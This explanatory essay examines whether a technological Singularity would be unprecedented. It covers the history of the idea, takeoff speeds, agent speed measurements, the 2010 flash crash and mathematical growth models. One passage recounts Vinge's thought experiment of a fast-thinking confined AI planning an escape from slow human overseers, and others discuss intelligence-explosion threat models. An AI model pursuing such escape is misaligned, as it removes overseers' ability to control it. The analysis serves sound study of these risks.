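# Why the Singularity may be unlike any prior technological change: suddenness, lack of precedent and the limits of prediction

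## What the Singularity is and why it is said to be different

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a hypothetical transition in which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to drive further progress. With all earlier technology, from fire to the microchip, people did the inventing. Machines that invent better than people would take over that role. Some writers conclude that human experience could not prepare us for the speed or direction of the change that followed. Others accept that such machines may be built but doubt much of that conclusion.

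A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would result if this process reinforced itself strongly enough.

### Origins

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Later writers have made much of the remark because von Neumann was one of the great mathematicians of the century and a pioneer of computing. But the remark is one sentence long and does not mention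 thinking machines, and Ulam does not record which of them chose the word. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in *Fortune*, *Can we survive technology*, dealt with a different worry, that an accelerating industrial revolution was running out of room on a finite globe.

The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the idea of the Singularity. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1965), in the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors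 could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good also thought that whoever could build a machine as intelligent as a person could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, who had argued on television that a machine merely as clever as a person would be pointless because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good gave no calculation for his estimate or for how quickly later designs would follow one another, although he thought the intelligence explosion was beyond question. The mathematics of self-improvement depends on whether each improvement makes the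 next one easier or harder to find.

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the machines Good had described. He first used it this way on a panel in 1982 and first did so in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. There he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

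Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He expected it to come between 2005 and 2030 and listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's because he thought von Neumann had meant normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed.

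### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "Singularity" for several ideas. The American AI writer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which people can date future inventions with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil |
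| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Predicting such minds takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and capability surges to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

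Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady historical growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They would have to assume that people can see beyond the event horizon. They would also have to assume that progress will stay on its old curve after much faster minds have taken over the research, which an intelligence explosion would rule out.

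Any one of the three could also be true alone. Human inventors with improving tools might speed up technology for another century without building a superhuman mind. That would be accelerating change, which seems to be roughly what von Neumann meant. Or engineers might build one superhuman machine and then find the next improvement so hard that neither they nor the machine could make it for decades. The machine's decisions would be difficult to foresee, but there would be no intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could also follow a period of fairly steady progress, and its outcome might be fairly predictable in outline if people knew the machines' goals.

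Few writers have kept the meanings so strictly separate. The table lists Vinge under "event horizon", but his 1993 paper also contains Good's feedback loop and a good deal about acceleration. The confusion has put some people off the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that go by the name.

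### What the analogies imply

The name comes from mathematics and physics, and it has led people to expect more than either analogy supports. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity property is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". For example, a line with a sharp corner has an ordinary height at the corner but no single slope, so anyone extending the line from its earlier slope would go wrong there. Von Neumann's supposed phrase, "essential singularity", also fits this reading, because near such a point a function does not settle towards any value, including infinity.

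Exponential growth, by contrast, contains no singularity. A quantity that doubles every year is finite at every date, and its curve is smooth. To reach infinity at a finite date, its doubling times must shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. This is singular growth, and no real process could follow it to the end. A steep exponential curve is therefore not, by itself, evidence for a Singularity in Vinge's sense. Vinge never required anything to become infinite, so the physical impossibility of infinite growth does not refute him.

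Vinge likened the failure of human forecasting once superintelligence exists to the breakdown of general relativity at the centre of a black hole, where the equations stop yielding predictions. Most physicists take this breakdown as a sign that the theory is incomplete. Read the same way, the comparison implies that present models of society and technology would fail, but not that later events would lack order or that no better model could describe them.

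Yudkowsky's label "event horizon" comes from the boundary around a black hole, which is separate from the singularity inside it. No signal gets out from within this boundary, so outside observers cannot see past it, but someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. Likewise, people might be unable to forecast the Singularity from a distance but still be able to follow it from day to day if it came slowly enough.

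Vinge softened his claim about how unpredictable the future would be after the Singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Ten years later he made a claim that is much easier to defend, writing only that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

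### Takeoff and its possible length

Takeoff is the usual name for the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Vinge distinguished two kinds. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about even when it began and ended. A hard takeoff lasts "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration because it affects which responses are feasible. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his three classes: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Vinge's soft takeoff of a few years would count as moderate in this scheme, so two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may expect the same thing. Reference works also define the terms differently. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* counts takeoffs lasting months as hard, while the textbook by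 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes fast takeoff as happening over days or even hours. The least confusing usage reserves "hard takeoff" for minutes to days with little or no warning and "soft takeoff" for years or longer, with a takeoff of several months counting as neither.

How long the transition lasts would depend partly on which work the machines take over. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, chip design or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires training a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Any takeoff lasting hours or days would almost have to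 be of this kind.

Vinge remarked that people might dispute when a soft takeoff began, and that seems to be happening in 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the Singularity has arrived. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, asked two South African experts, who agreed on which test to apply but not on whether it had been met. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund; Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, thought it evident that the world was in the early stages of the Singularity, and pointed to AI systems working at the frontier of human science.

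Yet a month earlier the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, which they treated as still to come (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), gave their timescale as years of progress compressed into months. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because someone who says the Singularity has begun may mean accelerating change rather than an intelligence explosion. A timescale of months is also much longer than 100 hours.

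### The argument in steps

The case for thinking the Singularity different from every earlier technological change comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The transition would be short in human time.
2. It would give little warning.
3. No past change is a close guide to it.
4. Nobody can foresee in detail what minds smarter than their own will do.
5. Therefore foresight and gradual adaptation, the usual ways of meeting a new technology, may not work.

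Vinge's writing covers the suddenness of the Singularity, its lack of precedent and the limits of prediction, though not all in one place. In 1993 Vinge expected it to happen faster than any previous technical revolution, and thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible. In 2005 Vinge compared it with the printing press, agriculture and fire, but found a closer analogy outside human history, in the rise of humankind among the animals. Good had already asked, about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

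Vinge drew the conclusion only for a hard takeoff, which he thought "quite possibly beyond any rational planning"; he saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft one. More recent writers reach the same conclusion from speed alone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that the world would have to handle a series of grave problems far faster than its institutions can manage, with no time for long deliberation or "slow trial and error".

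The premises are logically independent. A takeoff of a few days might follow ten years of plain signs, and a slow one might begin without anybody noticing. The first Moon landing had no precedent, yet engineers planned its course in great detail. Amateurs have been losing to chess masters for centuries, yet they still cannot predict a master's next move. Evidence for one premise may still make another more likely, since a very short transition would leave less time to notice anything.

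They also bear on different parts of the conclusion. Gradual adaptation works by making mistakes and correcting them, so the first premise is the main threat to it. If the transition took thirty years, people could learn as they went, even with no precedent and no ability to predict the machines. Foresight can draw on early signs, but under the second premise there would be none. It can take what forecasters call the outside view and reason from similar cases (the reference class), but under the third premise there are almost none. It can also take the inside view and reason from the workings of the case at hand, which the fourth premise limits. If only the first premise held, people could still prepare in advance for a change that they would have no time to correct once it started. Each premise therefore needs its own examination, starting with how much faster than people machines could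 think and act.

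## How fast machine thinking could make events move

Machines could shorten the transition without improving themselves, just by thinking faster than people. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Nerve signals travel at most about a hundred metres a second, while electrical signals cross a chip at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If engineers could run a mind no better than a human's on electronic hardware and make full use of the hardware's speed, it would do years of human thinking in moments.

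Vinge used this point against the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. If the prisoner spent five years planning an escape, the masters would have less than three minutes to notice. Vinge called a superintelligence that differs from a human mind only in speed "weak superhumanity".

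He chose the figure of a million as an example. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also stipulates its figure, but a much lower one. It counts research as fully automated when each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A short takeoff would look very different under the two figures.

| Thinking speed relative to a person | Clock time for a year of thought | Thought that fits into an hour | Thought that fits into 100 hours |
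|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | about 12 days | 30 hours | about 4 months |
| 1,000 times | about 9 hours | about 6 weeks | about 11 years |
| 1 million times | about 32 seconds | about 114 years | about 11,400 years |

The last column matters most, because Vinge suggested that a hard takeoff might last 100 hours. At his speed, that amounts to more thinking time than the whole of recorded history. At 30 times human speed, it amounts to 3,000 hours, which is about four months of thinking without sleep, or 75 forty-hour work weeks. A good researcher can do a lot in that time, but few people would expect one to transform the world.

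The speed of a mind depends on more than the switching speed of its parts. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using around a hundred trillion connections at once, and a computer may need many switching operations to reproduce a single firing of one neuron. Present language models do billions of arithmetic operations for every short piece of text they produce. Electronic parts are fast enough that a machine mind could still be fast, but measuring the speed of present systems requires timing them as they work.

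### How fast present systems work

The evaluation group METR has given the same tasks to skilled professionals and to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work with tools such as a code editor. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated through May 2026, agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. METR gives no exact ratio because the agents' time varies greatly with the company that runs the model. The comparison probably overstates the agents' speed advantage a little, since the professionals lacked the background that someone already in the job would have.

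METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take human experts, not on how fast a model works. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four hours, though the model itself may need much less time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the measure's main authors, says that people often misread the time horizon as how long an AI can work alone.

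*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, covers a wider range of occupations. It compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They took 96.4% fewer actions, or roughly one for every 28 human actions. By these averages, each agent action took about three times as long as a human one.

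That is nearly the reverse of the argument from transistors, because the agents finished early by taking fewer steps. METR gives the same main reason for its own results, saying that agents often write a program in one go where people work back and forth, and that agents have less to look up. The steps are not quite comparable, though, since one agent action may do the work of many human ones. According to eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers*, most people made a company logo by dragging shapes around in a drawing program, while agents wrote code to generate the image.

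These ratios also leave out failed work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) likewise counted only the work that succeeded. Someone has to check which work that is, and this takes time. PPC Land reports that in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford comparison, automation could slow people's work by 17.7% once checking time was included, apparently even when the AI worked eight times as fast.

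The highest of these measured ratios is below ten, far short of 30, and a ratio of a million remains a thought experiment. The 2025 agents are no longer current, and faster hardware could raise the ratio.

### Speed and quality

Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence relied too much on speed. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still lack human insight. Vinge used the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better as well as faster. He found it hard to say what such minds would be like, but believed that thinking about them would produce the best guesses about life after the Singularity.

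The dog example shows that speed cannot help with a problem that is wholly beyond a mind's ability. The objection is weaker for problems that human-quality thought can solve. If a problem would take a good mathematician fifty years of pure thought, a mind of the same quality running at Vinge's speed would solve it in less than half an hour.

One such mind might think for 11,400 years without matching 11,400 years of human progress. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains, but they did it in large populations, with new generations and constant contact with the world. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the mind at the speed he assumed. Later in the same paper, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand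 years of its own time, or about a day of outside time. Neither guess has evidence behind it, but both suggest that he did not expect endless returns from speed alone.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

A company can run more copies of a mind more easily than it can make one copy faster. More copies help when the work can be divided among them. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand copies could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system is hard to divide because each repair exposes new faults that nobody could have started on earlier, and that make sense only to someone who knows what was done before.

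Forethought puts rough numbers on the difference. In its simple model of AI research, with the computing power for experiments held fixed,

pace of progress ∝ (N^0.6 × s)^0.5

where N is the number of researchers working in parallel and s is their thinking speed. The power 0.6 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and getting in one another's way. The power 0.5 reflects the need for experiments as well as thought. Thirty times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Making each researcher think 30 times faster gives 30^0.5, or 5.5. Doing both increases the total amount of thinking 900-fold and the pace of progress only 15-fold. The powers are guesses, but any model in which parallel workers get in one another's way will rank speed above numbers.

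The same reasoning applies to any project that mixes thinking with waiting. If thinking takes up a share f of the original time and becomes s times faster, while the rest keeps its old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Speeding up one part of a task can only shorten the whole so much, because the other parts still take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that a project takes people a year, of which 90% is thinking and 10% is waiting. At 30 times human thinking speed, the project gets 7.7 times faster. At a million times human speed, it gets about ten times faster and still takes over five weeks. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would fit into 100 hours only if the waiting took no more than about 1.1% of the original year.

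### The pace of the outside world

Faster thinking would not by itself speed up physical processes. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach the strength that builders normally design for, and a container ship takes roughly a month from China to northern Europe. Cell cultures grow, chemical reactions run and patients respond to drugs at rates that depend on physics and biology. To a mind running at 30 times human speed, the ship's voyage would seem to last two and a half years, and at a million times human speed, about 80,000 years.

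People also cause delay. The ten minutes a manager spends on a question would be five hours for the slower of those minds and 19 years for the faster. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure counts the hours that agents ran, so it doesn't measure how fast they think, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An organisation could remove many such delays by letting the machines decide, but it would give up the human checks.

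A fast mind might also arrange its work to wait less, and Vinge's broader argument depends on this. Animals, he wrote, often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which tests possibilities in the real world. People can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would have roughly the advantage over people that people have over animals. On this view, a project's share of waiting can shrink, because a good enough model of a bridge or an engine can replace most of the tests.

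The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that such substitution has limits. Small errors in a model grow as it predicts further ahead, and beyond some point extra computing power no longer helps. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes this argument and accepts that the limits are real. Weather forecasters, for example, can take only a limited number of measurements, and thinking cannot supply the missing ones. Skill also depends on feedback. Experience improves chess masters and weather forecasters, who quickly learn whether they were right, much more than intelligence analysts, who may never find out. If a mind could test its ideas only once a month, thinking faster would not give it more feedback.

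Sotala nevertheless doubts that people are anywhere near the limits. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did at 100 days, mostly without special knowledge of the subject. Better thinking evidently got more out of the available information. Sotala concluded that AI systems might become major or even dominant actors within "mere days or weeks". He meant that nothing he had reviewed ruled this out, not that it was likely.

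How much faster thinking speeds up events depends on where the feedback comes from. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself without anything outside the computer having to move. Software tests, messages, payments and attacks on computer networks can likewise finish in seconds, but a power station still has to be physically built. Computer activity can also have physical effects, because software controls equipment and messages can persuade people to act. An attack on a grid's control system might black out a city within seconds, but nobody could build the grid that quickly, so faster thinking would probably speed up damage well before it sped up construction.

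### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Some events in financial markets already happen at machine speed. The best-documented is the "flash crash", in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

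The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about European government debt, and the value of unfilled orders to buy the E-Mini had fallen by more than half since the morning.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
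| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, begin to shed contracts they have just bought. The E-Mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
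| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to climb. |
| 2:45 to about 3:00 | Buyers vanish for many individual shares, and some trades go through at one cent or at $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most prices return to normal. |

The fund's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared. The sale took twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size by the same fund, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

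Ordinary programs caused the crash by reacting to one another faster than people could step in, and none of them had to be clever or to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-Mini transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

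The safeguard that ended the fall in the E-Mini was also automatic. It pauses trading when a cascade of orders would push the price outside a preset range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return. The company had an interest in saying so, but the regulators' staffs gave much the same account, and the timing fits. The pause did not stop the original seller, whose program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

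People affected the prices of individual shares more, and at first they made things worse. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves off so that staff could assess the situation. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an account by an SEC official, describes traders who could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault, and who stopped trading to be safe. With few buyers left, shares in Procter & Gamble fell to 36% below the previous day's price, then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. Buyers came back once they had checked their data. The SEC's staff took three months to finish analyzing the share market data, more than 6,000 times as long as the twenty minutes of greatest disorder.

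After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at poor prices stood, and that none of the market-wide circuit breakers, which were supposed to halt trading in a severe fall, had been triggered.

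The flash crash resembles a hard takeoff in its speed and in the confusion of the people watching, but it was much easier to stop. All E-Mini trading ran through a single exchange, which could halt it, and the exchange's engineers had foreseen that a cascade of orders might drive prices too far. The trading programs did nothing to get round the halt, whereas Vinge's imaginary prisoner spends years looking for a way out. The programs also did not become more capable during the crash. Falling prices tend to attract buyers eventually, which helps to limit a crash, and officials could undo the worst trades because those trades existed only as entries in a ledger.

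## Whether self-improvement could shrink the transition to hours

A human-level machine that thinks 30 times faster than a person is unlikely to become superintelligent through speed alone within the 100 hours of Vinge's hard takeoff. Recursive self-improvement might get it there, because each gain could make the next one come sooner. Researchers have modeled this process since at least 1985 with equations, which can be used to work out what a takeoff of hours would require.

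### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom put the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during takeoff, at first because a machine near human level would attract money and researchers. After a point he called the crossover, most of the effort would come from the machine itself, so each improvement would increase the effort available for the next. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

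Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, expressed Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance in symbols and found that the outcome depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, as Bostrom assumed, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. That could easily happen, since a system would probably find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. Benthall also pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. Without a separate way to measure it, recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress, so the ratio holds whatever happens.

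*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff "fundamentally circular". Bostrom suggested that one part of an AI might improve rapidly but contribute nothing until it passed a threshold, when the whole system would suddenly improve. But this would happen within days only if work on that part moved that quickly, which is the point in dispute. He also suggested that a new AI might absorb a vast library very quickly, but the essay argues that reading time matters less than the time between one version of an AI and the next, better one. Bostrom's best-known point is that the gap between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny compared with the range of all possible minds. A small gap can still take a long time to close, although a commenter on the essay noted that the size of the gap and the time needed to close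 it are probably related to some extent.

The charge of circularity seems fair for these examples, but it does not show that takeoff would be slow. Part of the essay's case for a slow takeoff is that no scientific project has ever moved so quickly. All those projects had human researchers, so they are better evidence about progress up to human-level AI than about what would follow it.

### When growth runs away

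Mathematical models of self-improvement usually merge effort and difficulty into a single number, the growth exponent p:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant. A high p means that more capable systems get much more done and that further progress does not become much harder.

| Growth exponent | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | Growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last | With p = 0, capability rises in a straight line |
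| p equal to 1 | Growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time | Compound interest at a fixed rate |
| p above 1 | Growth is singular, and each doubling takes less time than the last | With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before |

Benthall's constant recalcitrance corresponds to p = 1, and his rising recalcitrance to p = 0. Neither gives an infinity. For p above 1, the date of the infinity comes from adding up the time that each small gain takes. At capability A, a gain of dA takes dA / (k × A^p). Adding these times from the starting level A₀ all the way up gives

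time to infinity = 1 / (g × (p − 1))

where g = k × A₀^(p − 1) is the growth rate at the start.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through an illustration, not a forecast, in which g is 0.154 per month, a rate that would double capability every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. They set p at 1.39, based on a recent estimate of the returns to research. Capability then becomes infinite after 1 / (0.154 × 0.39), or 16.65 months. They also let improvements arrive at random, as discoveries do. If each improvement doubles capability, there is a 90% chance that the time to infinity is between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

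In the smooth version of this example, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. Even so, capability has already risen about 220,000-fold by the time only 100 hours remain. For the whole process to fit into 100 hours, the first doubling would have to take about a day instead of the example's nearly four months.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, and that knowledge in turn makes computers more powerful. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because better knowledge yields both faster computers and more of them, the growth is singular, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time.

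Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 produces an infinity in finite time, but that the infinity comes later as the exponent approaches 1. With k and the starting capability both set to 1, exponents of 2, 1.1 and 1.01 give an infinity after 1, 10 and 100 units of time. An exponent barely above 1 might therefore make no practical difference for generations.

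Moravec also found a kind of growth that the table leaves out. If capability A improves at a rate of A × (1 + log A), its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A stays finite at every date. Starting from 1, it passes 100 million within three units of time and 10^23 within four. Squaring the logarithm makes capability reach infinity at a finite date. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Kurzweil preferred the version without an infinity because he thought infinite information unlikely. Growth can therefore be super-exponential without being singular, although the two always go together in the equation with a fixed p.

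### Solomonoff's series

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had arrived at a singular equation well before Moravec. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began at the point where machines can do the work of computer scientists. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with c = 1 at the start. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for the rate of spending on machine researchers. He then assumed that

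dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

The first equation means that money adds machine researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set a at 0.1733 per year, so that the original human community would double the power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a × (c² − 1) / 2 + R

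Because c is squared, the growth reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. With R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff calculated that growth would reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than from the budget.

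Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid before that point, rather than as something that would happen. In the case where the infinity was 11 years away, he thought the scientific community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a simpler version of the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He supposes that AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster, and that they run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of their research and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of four years. After n doublings, the time left is 4 / 2^n years, which is about nine hours after 12 doublings.

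| Doublings completed | Speed relative to the start | Time left before the infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3 months |
| 8 | 256 | 5.7 days |
| 12 | 4,096 | 8.6 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes |

Doublings take hours or minutes only at the end of the series. The takeoff would last four years measured from when machines took over the research, but less than nine hours measured from the end of the twelfth doubling. For the whole series to take 100 hours, the first doubling would have to take 50 hours instead of two years.

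The model is also least believable at the end of the series. The last two minutes contain infinitely many doublings, and for each one the researchers must design faster computers, build them and move onto them.

### Rounds of improvement and how long they take

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord objects that improvement comes in rounds, because a better AI system cannot help with research until it is finished. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart also builds up in steps, but each lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Steps that short hardly matter, whereas a round of AI development can take months or years.

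The gains from one round also have to help with the next. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with a saver who buys a single bond. The bond adds to the saver's income, but further savings do not make it more valuable, so the process stops there. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, cautions that AI systems may get better at improving AI for a few generations without lasting acceleration.

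Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite too, however large the gains. Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
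2. The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

However large the gains, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date if generation times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, capability after four rounds, or a little over two years, is a number with 620 digits. It still never reaches infinity at a finite date, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, but that takes about a century, and after ten years capability is still below 12. Singular growth can therefore be slower than non-singular growth over any period people care about.

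If each round doubles the speed and the rounds shorten as before until they reach a minimum generation time, the four-year series changes as follows.

| | No minimum | Minimum of one day | Minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after four years | Infinite | 2,048 times the start | 32 times the start |
| Time to reach 4,096 times | 4 years less 8.6 hours | 4 years and 14 hours | 5 years and 9 months |
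| Time to reach 1,048,576 times | 4 years less 2 minutes | 4 years and 9 days | 7 years and 9 months |
| Eventual pace | No limit | Doubles every day | Doubles every three months |

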